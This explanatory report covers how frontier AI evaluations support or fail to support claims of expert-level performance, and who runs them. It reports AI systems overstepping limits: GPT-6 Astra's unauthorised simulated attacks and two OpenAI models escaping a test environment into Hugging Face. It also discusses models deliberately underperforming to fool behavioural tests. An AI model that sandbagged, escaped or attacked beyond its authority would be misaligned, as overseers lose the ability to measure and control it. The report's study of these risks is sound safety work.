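# What frontier-model evaluations show about expert-level task performance, and how such claims are bounded

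## What it means to say an AI system performs at expert level

Frontier-model evaluation is the testing of what the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models) can do. The companies that build the models, government institutes and some independent groups run these tests. They usually give the model a set of tasks and score its performance. A score of 60% means little by itself, so testers often compare it with people's score on the same tasks, called the human baseline. To claim expert-level performance is to say, based on this comparison, that a model does a defined set of tasks at least as well as a defined group of human experts.

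The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier models since November 2023. The first headline in its December 2025 *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* was that models had "far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology". The biology part of the claim is based on a private set of more than 280 questions. AISI's human experts averaged 38% on it, and the best models had by then outperformed them by up to 60%, according to the full *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

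### The five parts of the claim

That headline depended on five things, and changing any one of them could have changed it, even with the same model.

The tasks are what the model is scored on. Here it answered written questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. AISI also gave models a different kind of biology task, designing a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that laboratories use in genetic engineering) from start to finish. Models still struggled with this task, so a headline based on it would have been about a shortfall.

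The human baseline is the performance of people on the same tasks. AISI used PhD holders in relevant topics "or equivalent professionals", a group that included people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people in general, instead proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The same model answers would presumably have surpassed that baseline earlier and by a wider margin.

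Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. It involves choosing the prompt, the tools, the amount of computation and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps. When AISI improved one model's scaffold in its cyber security tests, the model's score rose by nearly ten percentage points. A gain of that size is enough to lift a model above a baseline it had just missed.

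A published score depends on how answers are graded, counted and reported. Open-ended questions have no answer key that a computer can match, so AISI uses a second language model to grade the answers against guidance written by experts. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by AISI researchers Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes counting correct answers both as a share of all questions and as a share of the questions the model attempted. A model that declines a third of the questions and gets the rest right scores 67% on the first measure and 100% on the second. The "60%" in AISI's biology result is relative to a baseline, and a score 60% above the 38% baseline is about 61% of the marks.

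A higher score on these questions does not by itself show that a system has expertise, or that it can help somebody do biology. AISI cautions below its headline that knowledge alone is far from sufficient to match the lab support a PhD researcher gives. Readers can accept the headline as a finding about answering questions, but they need other evidence to draw conclusions about laboratory work.

### Four ways to decide who is an expert

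The simplest way to define an expert is by credentials, as AISI did in biology. A doctorate is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that its holder has done the particular work being tested. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to name the experts' fields as well as their education or professional experience.

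AISI sorts its cyber security tasks into levels by years of experience, from "technical non-expert" up to "expert", which stands for at least ten years in the field. The level describes the skill a person would need for the task and does not mean that people with ten years of experience took the same test. The boundaries between levels are also slightly imprecise, since AISI's summary equates the apprentice level with less than a year of experience, while its glossary gives one to three years.

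A third way to judge expert-level performance is by how long a task would take a human expert. AISI reported that by mid-2025 the best models succeeded over 40% of the time on software tasks that would take an expert an hour or more. Experts estimated these times rather than measuring them. METR, a non-profit testing group, bases its best-known measure on the same idea.

Finally, testers can ask professionals in the field whether an AI system's finished work is as good as a professional's. This method suits jobs with no single right answer, and two evaluations of paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, use it. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* suggests watching for signs of progress such as an officially adjudicated win in a competition that no machine can grade, like certain essay prizes.

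"Expert level" can easily be true in one of these four senses but not the others. A new PhD has the credential but perhaps no years of practice, and a task that takes an expert three hours may mostly require patience. So within the same AISI report, "expert level" means something different for biology than for cyber security.

### What a sound human baseline needs

McCaslin and colleagues, drawing heavily on a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, set out what a developer should report about its human baseline. The developer should state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited, because a small sample makes the average noisy and recruiting from a single research group skews it. It should also report how much time participants had and how much they used, which tools were available, and what incentives they had to try hard. Human scores should be reported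 with the same statistics as the model's, and any differences between the two tests, such as a shortened version for people, should be disclosed. In the example McCaslin and colleagues wrote for an invented evaluation, fifteen PhD scientists get eight hours, access to the open internet but not to AI assistants, $200 an hour and bonuses for high scores.

Much of this is elicitation applied to people. Bored or hurried experts produce a low baseline, which makes the model look better by comparison. Pay is also hard to get right. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that paying a base rate per answer plus a bonus per correct answer led some people to type a short wrong answer to any hard question and move on. For large experiments, AISI now asks colleagues how they would get paid without doing the work.

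The people and the model should also take the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* requires that both get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Even careful testers interpret that rule differently, as two baselines for AI research skill show. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well models and researchers choose experiments, and *PaperBench* (2025) tests replication of published AI papers.

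| | *TasteVal* | *PaperBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Researchers with experience directly related to their task | Participants took the papers they felt most confident about |
| How many | 24 people, at least two per task | Three attempts at each of four papers |
| Preparation | 4–16 paid hours of reading in the field | The paper, an addendum and instructions close to the model's |
| AI help | A fixed coding model; no AI for designing experiments or interpreting results | Free use of assistants such as ChatGPT |
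| "Expert" score | Best attempt per task | Best of three attempts |

Both evaluations use the best attempt as the expert score, so a model that ties it has matched the best of two or three people, which is a higher bar than the typical expert. The PaperBench participants were allowed to use AI assistants, so their score is that of people with access to a model. The result also depended on when the scores were compared. In a 36-hour run, OpenAI's o1 led the humans early on and they overtook it after 24 hours, so a comparison at twelve hours would have put the model ahead.

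Published human baselines often lack the details a reader would need to check a claim of expert-level performance. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Just over half had no human evaluation, and another 27.7% gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues note that these are gaps in reporting and that the original studies may have been sound.

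Kang and colleagues then measured how much the missing details can affect human scores, using 960 pictures and questions. When participants saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of 20 models tested on the same items, 13 beat the first human score and six beat the second. Answering questions about pictures is not expert work, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with AISI's biologists. Still, viewing conditions alone changed the human score by 14 points, which is a reason to distrust any narrow win over a baseline whose conditions are not described.

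Developers' own reports are also incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria and found that many details were included inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

### What a success shows, and what a failure shows

When a model completes a task, testers learn that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on ability. It is usually solid evidence, except when the model succeeded without having the ability, for instance because the question and its answer were in its training data.

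A failure is much weaker evidence, since the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have brought it out. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cyber security in which GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type on one benchmark. When another team put the same model in a better scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

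A model's failure at a task shows inability only if testers tried thoroughly to elicit the ability, and how thorough they must be depends on the purpose of the test. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers need to be better at eliciting the ability than the attackers they worry about, which is feasible against amateurs but doubtful against a state. A negative result therefore shows only that skilled testers, with particular tools and a particular amount of computing, did not get the model to do the task. AISI warns that its own figures may underestimate what models can do at best, because it often cannot retrain a model for the test and does not use the maximum amount of computing.

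Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that behavioural tests can expose a model's shortfalls but cannot establish the upper limit of its abilities, however much effort goes into them. His formal argument treats both model and tester as agents that can tell some inputs apart and not others. If the model misses a distinction that the tester can make, it must give the same reply to two inputs that call for different ones, and the tester will catch it. If the model can make every distinction the tester can, and more, it can ignore the extra ones and answer as a weaker model would. No further prompting will detect the imitation if it is perfect. An argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability therefore has to assume that the model is cooperating. Whether real models underperform on purpose is a separate, empirical question.

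Most published failures are weak evidence of what AI cannot do, for mundane reasons. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 academic papers with the best model available at the time of testing and found that the median paper's models were well behind. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether that feature was on. Yet about half of all abstracts, by the paper's estimate, drew conclusions about "AI" in general. An abstract reporting that AI fails at some medical task may therefore be based on one small, old model given a bare prompt.

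### The margin of error on a score

Any test uses only some of the tasks it could have used, and with other tasks the score would have come out a little differently. The standard error of the mean (SEM) estimates how much:

SEM = s / √n

Here n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the success rates across them. In AISI's version, the model usually attempts each task ten times, so a task with three successes has a rate of 0.3. The formula is then applied to these rates.

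Suppose a model averages 60% on 50 tasks, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The standard error is 40/√50, or about 5.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 71%. If experts scored 55%, the test doesn't establish a difference between them and the model, even though the model's average is higher. Repeating the same 50 tasks would reduce the error only slightly, because the sample size is the number of tasks. Halving the error would require 200 tasks.

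The experts' score has an error as well. If it is also 0.057, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.057² + 0.057²), about 0.08, and the model needs a lead of roughly 16 points. Comparing the two task by task usually brings that down, since hard questions tend to be hard for everyone. A small panel adds uncertainty about the people, which a formula over tasks leaves out. (CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, put out draft practices for analysing and reporting such results in January 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.)

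All of this is unlikely to overturn AISI's headline biology result. With 280 questions and a similar spread, the interval would be about five points either side, and the best model led by about 23 points.

The confidence interval accounts only for the sampling of tasks, not for faults in the tasks themselves, which are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an automated check of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which found major faults in 25.7% of them, including 13.2% of those in mathematics and 41.5% of those in medicine. The interval also doesn't measure whether the tasks resemble real work. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that scores 60% on a standard set of questions will probably score about 60% on more questions from that set. But real work can run for days, in messy surroundings, and produce results that are hard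 to check. Adding 10,000 biology questions would make the interval very narrow without making the test more like real work.

A more direct test is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. AISI regards these studies as the gold standard for measuring how much a model helps a scientist, though they are slow and expensive. In one 2025 laboratory study, models failed to uplift novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice.

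## Who runs these evaluations and what they say their job is

Nobody outside a company can test its model before release unless the company provides access. The British and American government testing centres get access through voluntary agreements, while the European Union has been able to demand it by law since August 2026. A few non-profit groups and the developers also run tests. These bodies have different jobs, which largely explains what each one tests for and how much it publishes.

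### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says its purpose is to give governments a "scientific understanding" of the dangers that advanced AI poses. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It took its current name in February 2025.

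AISI therefore tests mainly for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety, such as skill in cyber attacks or dangerous chemistry and biology. It also studies how models influence people and how easily users can get around safeguards. It does not test every model. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it chose models by estimated risk, based on how much computing power was used to train them and how accessible they would be. It had about two dozen researchers then and now has more than 100 technical staff.

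For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It published its first public overview, a trends report, in December 2025. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government says it wanted to "cut through hype and misinformation". AISI still keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it withholds details of high-risk tasks because they could help someone do harm. Outsiders cannot check the score behind its headline about PhD-level expertise by rerunning the biology questions.

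The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its trends report "should not be read as a forecast", although in the same report it describes as plausible that the trend will lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years. AISI also says the report does not aim to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers", but it published separate evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

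AISI does not certify models as safe. In its 2024 account of its approach, it wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'", that it was not a regulator and that it was not responsible for decisions to release a model. It called itself a "secondary check". In October 2024 it added that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification. A month later it described the companies as "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". So when a developer announces that AISI has tested its model, readers learn very little about the results.

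AISI gets access to models through agreements with AI companies. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It also signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. In return, the companies get AISI's findings and help strengthening their safeguards.

### The American centre and its three names

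The American centre is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 it and AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) said it would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI.

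In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, so the new name says nothing about how capable the models are. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre these duties:

- to help write guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems
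- to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- to assess American and adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- to look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems
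- to develop methods and run evaluations with other agencies, including the defence department and the intelligence agencies
- to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

CAISI's examples of "demonstrable risks" are all risks of misuse by people. AISI also tests whether models have the skills they would need to escape human control, such as copying themselves to other computers. CAISI's list mentions covert behaviour by AI systems only in connection with adversaries' models. But CAISI introduces its examples of risks with "such as", which leaves it room to test for more. It does not ignore the subject, since it has published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

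The last duty is odd for a testing laboratory, because a body that measures the dangers of AI models must also argue against some of the rules that other countries might make in response.

On 5 May 2026 the centre, then still CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover tests before and after release and build on earlier partnerships that the government had renegotiated to fit its new priorities. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards. This tests ability better, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low on questions it could answer. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies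 can take part.

### Classified tests and unpublished results

CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, but the government has set up a second, classified system. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) administers classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities. Models that meet a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before the first release to selected partners. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require permits for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

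The public knows little about how this works. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House said on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to produce key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. If officials classify a model as a covered frontier model, outsiders will not be able to tell what level of skill that represents.

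Even CAISI's unclassified work has become harder to see. In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). NIST still lists new publications from the centre, including an assessment of a Chinese model released in August and draft guidance on uplift studies that is open for comment until February 2027. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, is therefore too broad in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The missing work appears to be mainly reports on leading American models.

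### The EU AI Office and the International Network

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these bodies that can compel a developer to cooperate. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also demand technical documents and order a company to correct faults.

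Its remit is broader than CAISI's. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks involving cyber security, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights. A test of expert-level skill is directly relevant to cyber security but hardly relevant to fundamental rights.

So far the Office has few staff for the powers it holds. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, about a third of AISI's technical staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office began by sending providers formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

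Legal powers also don't help the Office much if it doesn't know what to ask about. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his complaint and describes a new confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. This channel could prove as useful as the power to run tests.

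The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings government testing bodies together to work on methods, and has no comparable powers. In early 2026 it published a list of key practices and open questions, and in July its members met in Seoul to continue that work. Shared methods would help readers, because results are easier to compare when institutes recruit experts and report errors in the same way.

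### METR and Epoch AI

METR and Epoch AI are independent research groups with no official mandate. METR, formerly ARC Evals, focuses on what AI agents can do on their own and whether that could become dangerous. It supplied material for AISI's demonstrations at the 2023 summit, and AISI later used METR's method to estimate the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI studies broader trends in AI and runs FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark.

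Independence from government gives these groups more freedom to choose their questions and publish the answers, but it gives them no right to see an unreleased model. They also have some ties to the official bodies. For example, AISI paid Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about the automation of their work. METR and AISI both report that the length of tasks models can complete is growing quickly. They used different tasks but much the same method, so a flaw in the method would affect both results.

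### How a developer's capability threshold works

AI companies also test their own models, and they use some of the results to decide on safeguards. In a typical safety framework, the company describes in advance a dangerous level of ability and the precautions it will take if a model reaches that level. It then tests each new model to decide whether the model has reached it. OpenAI first published such a framework in December 2023, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed more broadly to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models.

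OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. No test measures this directly, because nobody can responsibly have a model attack real critical systems. OpenAI has to judge from the model's performance on safer tests and from expert opinion.

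The framework favours caution when that judgement is uncertain. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, then an upcoming model, and according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) it paused internal work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Being unable to rule out an ability is much weaker than showing that a model has it, though both conclusions may rest on the same test scores. Someone who claims that a model performs at expert level has to produce evidence that it does, whereas here OpenAI takes precautions unless it has good evidence that the model falls short.

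This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, provided the company is honest with itself. The company writes the definition, chooses the tests, interprets the results and bears the cost of any delay, so commercial pressure could lead it to rule the ability out too easily or test less hard than it should. Outside testing can help, and OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra.

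### Outside auditors by the end of 2026

The White House has asked the largest developers to bring in outsiders as well. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced what the companies had agreed. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each is also to announce a timetable for technical controls by then.

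The companies promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

It is unclear how much these voluntary pledges will improve evaluations of ability. The White House describes the controls as a way to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", which concerns models' behavior more than their ability. An auditor could check those controls without rerunning a test of biology or cyber skill. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as in financial accounting, where this arrangement depends on professional standards and legal liability.

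### Who has an interest in the result

The two government centres depend on the companies whose models they test. A developer that dislikes AISI's findings can in principle withdraw from the arrangement, and AISI would then lose some of the "priority access to top models" that it advertises to recruits. AISI also employs senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That would probably improve testing, since CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, but it is awkward for a testing body when a company it tests lobbies for its funding.

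AISI calls itself an independent evaluator, and its publications give some evidence of this. It reports finding weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, and it named both the model and the developer in its finding about GPT-6 Astra. An institute afraid of losing access would probably have phrased these results more vaguely or withheld them. Readers still cannot check what AISI left out. Cooperating with developers also has a benefit, because only they can provide the versions with weakened safeguards.

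Developers sometimes own or pay for the tests. OpenAI created PaperBench and GDPval and tests its own models against competitors' on both. It also funded the original FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which Epoch AI did not make clear at first. Epoch AI later acknowledged it should have been more open and said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. A developer's own test can still be useful. OpenAI, for example, published the PaperBench comparison even though its model did worse than the human researchers. But a developer can choose which tests to build and when to release them, and a reader who sees only the published ones can't correct for that choice.

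Governments also have a stake in the results. CAISI has to measure both American and Chinese systems while promoting American dominance in standards. It has kept publishing reports on adversaries' models but has reportedly stopped publishing them on leading American models. Even if every published assessment were accurate, the public would still get a lopsided picture. Working with another country's institute is a partial safeguard, as in the joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, but Britain is not neutral between the two countries. The British government also has its own interest, since its factsheet says the trends report should "highlight the world-leading technical work" of AISI.

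The Associated Press also reported that officials at CAISSI, which has no permanent director, had recently been told to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry. Others say that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and said Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI". In May the centre's then director, Chris Fall, had called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

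Under the June order, the NSA's director both helps to set the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres take no money from the developers, and they already have secure facilities and government contracts, so the extra time and cost should be manageable. They would still be working for the government, however, since the Department of Defense would choose them and federal agencies would keep the final decision.

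## Chemistry and biology: AISI's questions, lab protocols and studies of novices

In biology, testers have asked AI models questions, had them write plans for experiments, and given the models to beginners who then tried to do the experiments. The evidence of expert-level performance is strong for written answers and much weaker for laboratory work.

### Questions that PhD holders mostly got wrong

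AISI also has a private set of more than 280 chemistry questions, on which its experts averaged 48%, compared with 38% in biology. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the biology experts, which works out at roughly 23%. They overtook those experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored about 61%, the result behind AISI's headline.

That headline covers both subjects, but in the text below it AISI puts only biology far ahead and describes chemistry as "fast catching up". AISI also gives two figures for its biologists, an average of 40–50% in the text and 38% in the chart. If the true average were 45%, a model scoring 61% would still be ahead, but by about a third rather than 60%.

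A score of 61% can be "beyond PhD level" because the PhD holders lost most of the marks. Experts wrote the grading guidance, so presumably somebody knew the answers. But a doctorate is narrow and these questions range over a whole science, so a biologist who could answer everything in her own specialism might still do badly on the full set. The result shows that the best models know more across biology than a typical PhD holder does, but not that they know more than the right specialist for each question. A model that scores 61% also loses nearly two in five marks, which is a problem for a user who can't tell the good answers from the bad ones.

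The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions for virologists, avoids part of this objection because it compares models with experts in their own sub-areas. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model in 2025 outperformed 94% of the virologists even in those sub-areas. The experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The ban on colleagues makes the comparison cleaner, but virologists can usually ask colleagues for help at work.

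The 94% is a share of people, not of marks, so it doesn't show how many questions the model got right. The format is also strict, because each question has between four and ten statements and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get an eight-statement question fully right only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Experts and models can therefore know a good deal and still score low.

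### Advice when an experiment goes wrong

Experiments often fail, and knowing why is a large part of a scientist's skill. AISI scored the troubleshooting questions in its two sets separately. Its experts got 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested did. The best scored almost 90% above the experts in relative terms, which is about 83% from a baseline of 44%. This is a more impressive result than the one AISI chose for its headline, because the lead is wider and the model makes far fewer mistakes.

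Models took longer to become able to give advice from pictures. AISI wrote questions about problems a novice might meet while following a protocol, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. Each question combined an image with the sort of text a beginner would write. On three such tasks, the experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%. Models were far worse than a PhD student from a relevant laboratory until mid-2025, when AISI first saw some outperform the experts. AISI ran each task 20 times per model, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

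In these questions, however, someone has already done part of the user's work by noticing that something is wrong and taking a useful photograph of it. Beginners may do neither. In a laboratory trial that same summer, 40% of participants with access to AI models never uploaded an image.

### Written protocols and the models that grade them

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Writing a good one takes an expert several hours, and there are many acceptable ways to do it, so AISI has language models grade the protocols, as it does for its questions. The scale runs up to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The grader works upwards and stops at the first requirement the protocol fails to meet. A score below 5 means something essential is missing and the experiment would not work.

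AISI first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024. It later had some of these protocols tried in a laboratory, where they proved workable. A laboratory trial is better evidence than a grade, but AISI describes these as "select protocols", so the finding may not hold for the rest.

The reliability of the other scores depends on the graders. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe in *Long-Form Tasks* how AISI was checking them in December 2024. The grader scored each protocol ten times, and AISI took the median to limit the effect of an occasional odd grade. For each task, AISI then picked five protocols at random from those the grader had rated feasible and had two human experts grade them again. This check is much more likely to catch a grader that is too generous than one that is too harsh, because nobody rechecks rejected protocols. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the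 grader will mark down a sound method if the experts who wrote the guidance did not think to include it.

In the published example, models had to explain how to genetically modify a petunia. The grader rated 86% of the protocols by OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those by a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When experts regraded a small sample of the "feasible" protocols from this task, they lowered the scores of more than 70%. Most of the discrepancy came from one requirement. The guidance required protocols to name a particular component, but the models often described it only in general terms, and the grader accepted this. Grading each protocol ten times doesn't correct this kind of error, because the grader is likely to be just as lenient each time.

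The experts' grades weren't obviously closer to the truth. The experts followed the guidance literally instead of using their own judgement, and Pencharz and colleagues wonder whether naming the component affects the chance of success. AISI should drop the requirement if it doesn't, and otherwise tell the grader to apply it strictly. Someone has to find each disagreement before AISI can resolve it, and AISI expected to keep finding new ones as models wrote more detailed protocols.

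After several rounds of such corrections, the automated grades correlated strongly with those of experts. Correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, because a grader that scored every protocol two points too high would correlate perfectly with the experts and still pass protocols that should fail. Pencharz and colleagues also report that the grader sometimes gave credit for things that were not in the protocol, that it could not check facts, and that corrections made for one task helped little with the next. In mid-2025 AISI introduced a statistical framework that estimates a grader's reliability in the same analysis that answers the main research question. AISI still called the checking of graders "a significant focus" in its trends report that December.

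Pencharz and colleagues also regretted having no human expert scores to compare with the models'. A year later, AISI listed protocol writing among the skills at which models outperform PhD-level experts. It gave the experts' scores for the question sets but not for protocol writing, so readers have less evidence for judging this claim than the others.

### Tasks that models could not finish

The counter-evidence in AISI's trends report comes from plasmid design, where a model has to produce a finished piece of work. AISI gave models web search and specialist software and tested parts of the job separately. The models could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, even when AISI did not tell them which ones to look for. They made mistakes in later steps, such as putting the parts in the wrong order. AISI still thinks AI help could shorten such work from weeks to days. That is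 plausible if a trained person corrects the order, but much less plausible for someone who wouldn't notice the mistake.

AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so the plasmid result is more than a year old. Newer models have trouble with a different kind of task, choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a paper from a small company called Gamow Labs, took 20 such decisions from the records of real laboratories and gave AI agents only what the scientists had known at the time. It graded each choice on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria drawn from what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

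The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. This is some evidence against the idea that a model that answers questions better than a PhD holder can do a PhD holder's job. However, the 41% score doesn't measure how the agents compare with scientists, because another good laboratory might have chosen a different experiment and lost marks for it. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% intervals are also wide, running from the low thirties to the high forties.

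*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's reason was that earlier tests relied on images and charts chosen for scientific papers, which are less ambiguous than what scientists see from day to day.

### What 4.7 times the odds means

All of these tests measure what a model does by itself. Governments worry about whether a model could help an untrained person make something dangerous, and uplift studies come closer to testing this.

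AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 20% of the internet group succeeded. Their odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which convert to a probability of 1.175/2.175, or about 54%. Mistakenly multiplying the 20% by 4.7 would give 94%.

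The practical meaning of the result depends heavily on that starting point:

| Success with the internet only | Success with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Range for odds of 2.8 to 7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13–29% |
| 20% | 54% | 41–66% |
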